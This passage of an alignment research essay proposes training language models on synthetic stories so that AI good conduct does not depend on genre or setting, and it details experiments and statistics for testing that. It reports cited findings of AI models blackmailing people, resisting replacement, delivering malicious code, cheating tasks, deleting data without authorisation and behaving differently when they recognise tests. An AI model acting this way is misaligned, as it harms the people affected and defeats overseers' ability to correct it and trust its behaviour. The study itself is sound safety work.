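Any two of these texts form a counterfactual pair, since the context differs but the AI's conduct is the same. The thriller is the clearest mismatch, because readers expect HALBERD to seal the cabin door. The pastoral tale fits readers' expectations, and the set includes it so that the same decision also appears in a familiar setting. The log adds a context, a canteen's records, in which few texts in the mixture probably show software either as a sinister character or making a hard moral choice. A deployed agent's work also looks more like the log than like the other three texts.

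All four stories are about food to keep the stakes the same. If the thriller had been about oxygen, concealing the error could have killed the crew, and a model might reasonably infer that the danger had changed the AI's decision.

A writer model will tend to disturb this control. If asked to turn the farm into a thriller, it may add a saboteur or a corpse because thrillers usually have one. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, analysed a related problem mathematically. They showed that when a machine makes counterfactual examples by guessing the most likely context of a text, training a classifier on those examples may not make it ignore context. A language model writing fiction similarly tends to choose likely details, though it is not exactly such a machine.

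ContextLift avoids this problem by borrowing real text. A developer could do something similar with stories by taking the opening page of an existing thriller, with permission if necessary, and having the writer model continue it with an AI that behaves well. The training corpus would then contain examples of good conduct following sentences that usually lead to bad conduct.

Writing each dilemma in forty genres would repeat the rest of its content in every version, here a small error and a fair-minded employer, and the model might learn that AIs confess small errors to fair-minded employers. Joshi and He found that narrow edits can strengthen other correlations, which suggests using many dilemmas with a few settings each.

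### How mismatched stories can go wrong

A deliberate mismatch can create a new cue. In the main ContextLift experiment, harmful examples still outnumbered the copies by ten to one, so the situation remained a good predictor of harmful answers. The method presumably worked because the request was a better predictor. The opening of a thriller contains no request, so if a human-written thriller with a murderous computer and a seeded one with an honest computer start alike, the model has to predict the computer's conduct from whatever differs, which may be the writer model's prose style. It could learn that computers are honest in thrillers written in that style and murderous in the rest.

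As with balanced seeds, using several writer models or openings by human authors would weaken this cue. A more ambitious option is to make the honest computer recognisably the same character as the assistant, which gives the model a legitimate feature to use. The model could then still predict, correctly, that computers in thrillers are often dangerous, but that it will behave differently itself. But good conduct might then depend on the character's name, as it did to some extent in Claude.

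The writer model may also turn a mismatched story into parody, since a sinister computer that turns out to be kind is an old joke. The trained model would then learn about conduct in comedies rather than thrillers. To check for this, a developer could cut each story just before the AI's decision and have a judge model, without access to the seed, classify the genre and tone. The story also needs a real source of tension, which in HALBERD's case is Ruiz's fear that the AI will resist her. If the tension always came from a human villain, honesty could become linked to the presence of villains.

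Finally, a model that sees the same decision in every setting might learn to ignore settings, including facts that should change what it does. Bakman and colleagues showed that training on good conduct can carry that conduct into contexts where it is wrong. The remedy is to add pairs that share a context but differ in one relevant fact that changes the right action. Suppose a reporter, instead of Dunphy, walks into the mission and asks how long the soup will last. The machine should decline to discuss the mission's stock and send him to Dunphy. She has the right to decide what to tell him, though keeping the same information from her would have been a deception.

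These pairs resemble the film reviews, where a small edit changed the verdict. But the AI behaves well in both versions, so the developer never has to write a story in which it behaves badly.

### Training for consistent answers

A developer who wants a model to behave the same way in every context could train for that directly. *Consistency training* rewards a model for giving similar outputs to related prompts, and it usually needs no examples of correct answers. In one version, the model answers a plain prompt, then learns to give the same answer when the prompt contains a distracting cue, such as a noir opening.

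Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency training methods on models they had deliberately trained to have one of four faults. One fault was a spurious correlation. In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance had ratings of 3 or 4, and the test data reversed this relationship. The table shows how often consistency training reduced each fault, with the results of all seven methods combined. Chance would produce 50%.

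| Fault | Runs in which the fault decreased |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% of 160 |
| Cheating to score well on a task | 63% of 175 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% of 173 |
| Agreeing with users' mistakes | 25% of 174 |

On its own, the version that adds a cue to a plain prompt did slightly better on the spurious correlation. The fault decreased in 70% of 20 runs, by 13.2 percentage points on average, but the decrease was not statistically significant. A similar method that matches the model's internal activations reduced the fault in only 30% of runs.

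The result bears on stories only indirectly, because a link between a word and a rating is very different from a link between a genre and an AI's integrity. Africa and Mani's explanation of why consistency training made their models agree more with users' mistakes is more useful. The models already did this on plain prompts, and the training reinforced this behaviour. They note that earlier researchers got better results with models that behaved well to begin with.

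A story-trained model's behaviour would therefore depend heavily on which prompt supplies the answer to be copied. If the model is honest in gentle tales but less honest in plain office work, using the office prompt as the standard would make it less honest in the tales too. The developer would have to find contexts where the model behaves well and copy its answers from those. Mismatched stories avoid this problem because the developer specifies the good conduct.

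### Giving the reasons

The other remedy, stating the AI's reasons, makes the intended rule easier to learn. If an AI in a story explains that someone is relying on a wrong number, a model can use that fact to predict conduct both on a farm and in an office, because the same fact can occur in either setting.

Kutasov and colleagues have the best evidence that reasons matter, though it comes from chat data. They first built thousands of scenarios much like their honeypots and collected about 10,000 responses in which the assistant did not misbehave. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on these responses lowered its average misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%.

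The researchers then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt, which they deleted before training. The best instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly and within established rules, and leave final decisions to people. The assistant still refused the bait, but it also discussed its ethical obligations.

| Training data | Approximate size | Misconduct afterwards |
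|---|---|---|
| No additional training | none | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, right action with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, enlarged | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting step | similar | 19% |

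The difference between 15% and 3% may not come from the reasons alone, because the instruction also made deference and openness more prominent. Dataset size doesn't explain the difference, since the results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 examples.

The advice data is the most relevant to context dependence. In these conversations a user faces the dilemma, and the assistant only gives advice, with no tools and nothing of its own at stake. For example, a security architect for a power grid wonders whether to let automated defences act with less human approval. On the honeypots, training on this data worked as well as training on 28 times as much text resembling them, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated test of conduct. Good conduct therefore transferred to a very different context without any mismatched examples.

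The quality of the reasoning was essential. The advice data did almost nothing without the last step, in which Claude rewrote each response after comparing it with the relevant part of its constitution. A story corpus whose characters offer stock phrases about honesty might also have little effect.

This may not apply to stories. Claude Sonnet 4 had already been through full post-training, and both the advice and the honeypots involve the assistant itself. With stories, a model must apply a fictional character's reasons to its own conduct, a step the advice data did not require.

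### Documents that settle what examples mean

A set of stories can support more than one lesson, and other documents may influence which one a model learns. To test this, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, wrote two specifications for an assistant that prefers cream cheese to Brie. One attributed the preference to a liking for affordable things, the other to a liking for American things. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

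The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second became more pro-American in its political opinions. The conversations were consistent with both values, and the documents determined which one each copy learned. Seeded stories are ambiguous in a similar way. Documents that discuss the stories and say that the setting made no difference might make a model more likely to learn that AIs are honest everywhere, though Li and colleagues did not test this kind of choice.

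The method was tested on agents tempted to protect themselves from replacement. Documents about the specification, followed by simple conversations that demonstrated it, reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced it nearly as much.

They also compared three specifications with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third added more detailed rules to match the second's length. Both additions reduced misconduct, but explaining the values did more to stop the model from reinterpreting its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explained values and to 12% with extra rules.

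Baines and colleagues tried to reproduce these findings and got weaker results. In the cheese experiment, documents praising affordable or American things might simply make a model like those things, whatever it learns from the conversations. To isolate the effect on learning, they measured how strongly each model showed the value, T, and calculated:

interaction = [T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)]

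A positive result means the documents changed T more when the cheese conversations followed. Of the twelve results (six models, two values each), six were clearly positive, one was marginally positive, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent, although they trained each model only once.

They did confirm the large reduction in agents' misconduct. But when 2% of the conversations contradicted the specification, misconduct in Qwen2.5-32B rose from 6% to 31%. That was still far below the 65% they measured without the documents. When 20% of the conversations contradicted the specification, the benefit over the original model was gone.

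Another experiment by Baines and colleagues suggests that explanations work poorly without examples. They trained models on documents about all seven clauses of the shipping charter and then fine-tuned them on decisions that involved only five. On the other two clauses, one model followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without the charter documents. A second model improved only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when they replaced the documents that showed dispatchers applying those two clauses with documents that only described the clauses.

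This favours combining the two remedies in stories that show the conduct in unexpected settings and give the reason for it. The wording of the reason also matters, because it can tie the conduct to the context again. If the engine in the barn had said that a farm machine owes its farmer an honest count, the model could learn a rule about farms. The reason it gave, "You are planning on my number", applies just as well to the site manager.

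## How to test a corpus and a model for context dependence

A developer can look for a link between context and conduct in the stories before training and in the model's behaviour afterwards. Counting stories takes fewer resources, but only tests of the trained model show whether it learned the link.

### Labelling the finished stories

Seeds are poor labels because the writer model and the filters change what ends up in the corpus. A judge model should label the finished text, preferably in two passes. In the first pass, it reads each story up to the AI's decision, without seeing the seed, and records the genre, setting, tone, narrator and anything else the developer thinks might matter, such as whether there is a villain. In the second pass, it reads only the decision and the AI's reasons, and records which principle the AI followed. A judge that did both at once might label a story's tone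 as gentle because the AI in it was honest.

A fixed list of labels covers only the features the developer thought of. A tool like TURF, which Murray and colleagues used on chat data, starts from free-form descriptions instead. With such a tool, a developer might discover that shutdown scenes in a story corpus usually take place during storms.

### Measuring the association

In the earlier filter example, 900 shutdown stories and 800 stories about keeping a confidence were space opera, while 300 and 800 were pastoral. *Cramér's V* compares such counts with the counts expected if genre and principle were independent. Space opera makes up 1,700 of the 2,800 stories, so independence would put 1,200 × 1,700 / 2,800 ≈ 729 shutdown stories there. For each of the four cells, one squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count. The sum, χ², is about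 180, and

V = √(χ² / (N × (k − 1))) = √(180 / 2,800) ≈ 0.25

where N is the number of stories and k is the number of genres or the number of principles, whichever is smaller. V is 0 when there is no association and 1 when the association is complete.

*Mutual information* measures how much the context reduces uncertainty about the principle, in bits:

I = Σ P(c, b) × log₂ [P(c, b) / (P(c) × P(b))], summed over every context c and principle b

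The table applies both measures to invented corpora from earlier sections. The last two columns show how often a reader would name the right principle by always picking the most common principle in each context, and by always picking the most common principle overall.

| Corpus and context | Cramér's V | Mutual information | Right guesses using context | Right guesses without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
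| Filtered stories, by genre | 0.25 | 0.05 bits | 61% | 57% |
| Village and office stories, by setting | 0.80 | 0.53 bits | 90% | 50% |
| Three-way link, by setting | 0 | 0 bits | 50% | 50% |
| Three-way link, by setting and tone together | 1 | 1 bit | 100% | 50% |

Checking the setting alone reveals nothing in the corpus with the three-way link. Neither statistic shows which combinations are responsible, so the developer still has to read the table of counts.

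Both measures can also show an association that arose by chance. Suppose 40,000 stories each have one of 304 eras and one of 58 principles, drawn independently. The mutual information would still be about 0.3 bits, six times the figure for the biased filter, because most combinations have only a few stories. The developer can estimate this chance level by shuffling the principles among the stories and recalculating.

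If every AI in the corpus behaves well, the developer has to measure how story context correlates with good and bad conduct across the whole training mixture. In the earlier mixture, V between genre and good conduct was 0.32, and adding 40,000 stories outside science fiction in which the AI behaves well raised it to 0.55.

### Predicting conduct from context alone

A classifier can combine many pieces of context, including some that nobody labelled. The developer trains it to predict the principle from the openings of most of the stories, then tests it on the rest. The developer has to keep all versions of a dilemma together in either the training set or the test set, or the classifier can predict the principle by recognising the dilemma. If the classifier does no better than always guessing the most common principle, it has found no usable link between context and principle.

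A high score is harder to interpret, because the opening may contain a good reason for the behaviour. If it says that the counting engine has counted a bin twice, a confession should become more likely, since there is an error to confess. The text given to the classifier should therefore stop before the dilemma appears. The developer can also check which words the classifier relies on. It would be worrying if it predicted honesty from "swallows" rather than from a word like "miscounted".

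A low score from a weak classifier offers little reassurance, because the trained model may learn patterns that the classifier misses. A fine-tuned language model is a stricter test than a classifier that only counts words. Even a perfect score doesn't show that training will make the assistant use the link between context and behaviour.

### Errors shared by the judge and the writer model

Random labelling errors make a link look weaker. If the judge gets the setting wrong in one story out of five, the V of 0.80 for the village and office stories falls to 0.48.

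Errors shared by the writer model and the judge can completely hide a link between context and behaviour. If the writer model turns comic shutdown seeds into solemn stories, a judge that makes the same mistake about comedy may label them comic. The labels would then be balanced across tones even though the stories were not.

One way to look for such errors is to have several models write stories and several models label every story. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used this design for a different question, with six models judging whether transcripts came from tests or real use. All the transcripts came from real use, so the model that produced them should not have mattered, but it explained 11.25% of the variation in the judgements. The judges gave similar average scores to transcripts from their own model family (0.498) and from other families (0.521), but all six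 rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

This suggests that a judge from another company is a limited safeguard, because judges can agree and still share a bias. People should also label a few hundred stories, chosen from every combination of genre and principle that matters.

### Misconduct rates and cue gaps

For the trained model, the basic measure is the *misconduct rate* in each context, the share of answers in which the model breaks the intended rule. An average over contexts can hide a failure in one of them, and an average over questions can also mislead. In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, average misalignment under the coding prompt rose with the share of insecure code, but misalignment on a question that offered to grant the AI one wish sometimes fell.

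The *worst-context rate* is the highest of these rates. It matters because a deployed agent may spend all its time in one context. However, this rate is easy to overestimate. If a model's true rate is 5% in each of twenty contexts and the developer collects 100 answers in each, the highest measured rate will average about 9%. The developer should therefore pick the worst context using half of the answers and measure its rate on the other half.

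Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, warn of a similar error in test design. If researchers adjust a scenario that threatens an AI until the AI misbehaves, misbehaviour is likely to decrease somewhat after any further change, including removing the threat, because they selected the scenario for its extreme result. For the same reason, a search tool such as SURF can only suggest cues to test.

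The *cue gap* compares prompts that differ only in a cue:

cue gap = misconduct rate with the story cue − misconduct rate with a control cue

Suppose the model has paid an invoice twice and the client asks whether everything is in order. The story version might begin, "It has rained on the harbour since Thursday, and the office smells of wet coats." The control version might begin, "The office moved upstairs on Thursday, and the new chairs have arrived." The control opening has to be about an unrelated topic, because any extra sentence can distract a model. In Mai and Kaczér's medical experiment, everyday cues alone produced 11.7% misaligned answers, compared with 58.2% for medical cues.

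The cue must also not change what the prompt asks for. Mai and Kaczér's judge model classified 14 of their 80 legal prompts as ones that could be read as requests for legal advice once the cue was attached. With generic safety data, the tested model gave misaligned answers to 75.5% of those 14 prompts and 35.9% of the other 66, so including the 14 would have exaggerated the gap.

Testing a second model trained on different data shows whether the cue itself makes the task harder. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in the style of one of Tülu 3's datasets. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while the results of another model, Qwen2, hardly changed.

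To test many kinds of context at once, a developer can draw the contexts of test prompts independently, much like seeds, and fit a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + e(era) + t(tone) + f(form)

Here p is the misconduct rate, b is a constant, and the other terms are the fitted effects of each value. Järviniemi and colleagues used this method for twelve features of test scenarios, including the date and the amount of irrelevant text. They prefer to compare odds, p / (1 − p), because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much larger relative change than one from 50% to 54%. As written, the equation adds the separate effects, so it leaves out any effect that appears only when a particular era and tone occur together.

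### Why whole genres should stay out of training

If a corpus contains thrillers, a model that behaves well in a new thriller prompt may have learned a general rule or only how to behave in thrillers. To distinguish the two, the developer has to exclude the whole genre from the training stories and use it only in tests. Excluding only a few thrillers doesn't help, because the model can still learn the genre from the rest. It is better to exclude several genres, since a single one may happen to resemble something in the corpus.

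Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios much like the tests brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, the model misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

### An experiment with two corpora

A direct test needs two corpora with the same dilemmas and decisions that differ only in how the story's context relates to the AI's conduct. In this proposed design, writer models write four stories for each of 2,000 dilemmas, one in each of four genres. The AI makes a good decision in three of the stories and a bad one in the fourth.

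| Genre | Tied corpus | Crossed corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Pastoral tale | 2,000 good | 1,500 good, 500 bad |
| Fable | 2,000 good | 1,500 good, 500 bad |
| Noir | 2,000 good | 1,500 good, 500 bad |
| Work log | 2,000 bad | 1,500 good, 500 bad |

Both corpora have 8,000 stories, and 75% of the decisions in each are good. In the tied corpus, genre fully predicts whether a decision is good, while in the crossed corpus the two are unrelated. A second tied corpus, with the bad decisions in the fables instead of the work logs, would show whether any effect depends on something specific to work logs.

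The bad decisions represent the badly behaved AIs in the rest of a real training mixture. A developer who does not want to train on bad conduct could instead tie principles to genres, for example by using only fiction to show AIs accepting shutdown.

A separate copy of a base model trains on each corpus, and a baseline copy trains on the same amount of ordinary text without the stories. All copies then receive the same chat training. The tests use new dilemmas in four kinds of prompt: the genres in the corpora, unseen genres such as thrillers and incident reports, plain chat, and agent tasks with software tools. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of documents about Claude's constitution survived reinforcement learning, but the benefit of stories may not, so the tests should be repeated after each stage of training.

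The results could help to separate the four explanations for a fading effect.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model ties conduct to context | Compared with the crossed model, the tied model behaves better in fiction and worse in work logs, incident reports and agent tasks |
| Too little training | The crossed model's good conduct also fades outside the stories, and a larger crossed corpus reduces misconduct in every test |
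| Stories make AI misconduct more salient | A crossed corpus with mostly bad decisions reduces misconduct about as much as one with mostly good decisions |
| The model does not identify with the characters | The crossed model expects AI characters to behave well, but does so itself only when told that it is one of them |

Before chat training, the experimenters should also check how each model predicts an AI will behave in a new work log. If the tied model doesn't predict bad conduct, it has not learned the link, and the later tests provide little evidence about context. If it does predict bad conduct but behaves well in agent tasks, it has learned something about a genre without applying it to itself, which is harmless.

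### How many answers the tests need

Suppose the crossed model misbehaves in 5% of agent tasks and the tied model in 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, the number of independent answers needed from each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,055

The first bracket comes from the significance level and the desired chance of detection. Halving the difference, to 5% against 6.5%, raises the required number of answers to about 3,770. Comparing the cue gaps of two models also takes more answers, because it involves four rates. If the tied model's rate under the story cue is 8% and the other three rates are 5%, each of the four conditions needs about 1,880 answers.

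Answers to the same prompt are correlated because some prompts are more tempting than others. With m answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 1,055 becomes about 2,950. At the same correlation, 100 answers to each of eight questions provide as much information about prompts in general as 38 independent answers. Using the same prompts for both models recovers some of the lost precision because differences between prompts partly cancel.

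Sampling more answers from each model cannot make up for too few training runs. Three of Mai and Kaczér's legal models, which differed only in their random seed, gave 32.4%, 47.2% and 46.8% misaligned answers under legal cues. Someone comparing one tied model with one crossed model could easily mistake such variation for an effect of the corpus.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and many models can recognise one. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li and colleagues asked twelve models to classify 746 transcripts from tests and real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that test and deployment prompts produced distinguishable internal activations in all six models it examined. According to *Evaluation Awareness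 Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), possible clues that a prompt is a test include rigid formatting, such as multiple choice, and questions the model remembers from known benchmarks.

Recognition can bias the results in either direction, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may misbehave more because nobody can get hurt, while one that suspects a test of its alignment may behave better. In their simulated security exercises, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of runs, and its reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in 2%. Later Anthropic models tried this in 1% of runs or fewer, but they also suspected a test much more often, so the researchers can't say how much of the improvement came from better alignment.

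There is some evidence that recognising a test matters less than this suggests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did when they didn't say so. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a specially trained version of the open model Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed someone in 13 of 120 runs. When the prompt said that the scenario was real, the count was 8, 13 or 20, depending on where the statement appeared. But the model rarely suspected a test even without the statement, and 120 runs can reveal only large differences.

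In the proposed experiment, the tied and crossed models get identical prompts, so test recognition should affect both about equally unless the stories changed how readily they classify a prompt as a test. Test recognition is more likely to distort the cue gap, because a noir sentence before an office question may itself look like a test. Experimenters should have the models rate how test-like each prompt is and compare cues with similar ratings.

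### Test prompts that read like fiction

A story-trained model may behave well in a dramatic test, such as the blackmail scenario, only because the test reads like another story. People or judge models can screen prompts for realism. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) includes a ten-point realism scale, with low scores for giveaways such as a chief executive called John Smith and middling scores for overly convenient coincidences. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), people rated 100 scenarios on plausibility, naturalness and other qualities. The paper notes that unusual cases score lower on plausibility but are essential for testing alignment, so removing every implausible prompt would remove some of the most important ones. A developer can instead write a dramatic and a dry version of each dilemma and report the results separately.

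Real work records are a better source of dry prompts. Li and colleagues collected transcripts of coding agents that had deleted data or taken unauthorised actions, and cut them around the misbehaviour. A developer could stop such a transcript just before the agent's decision and let the story-trained model continue it.

Test prompts should come from people or from a model that wrote none of the stories. If the same model wrote the prompts and the stories, the prompts' prose style alone could bring out good conduct. Rewriting only the end of a machine-written transcript would not be enough to hide its origin. When Li and colleagues had models regenerate up to the last nine messages, the original writer still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed.
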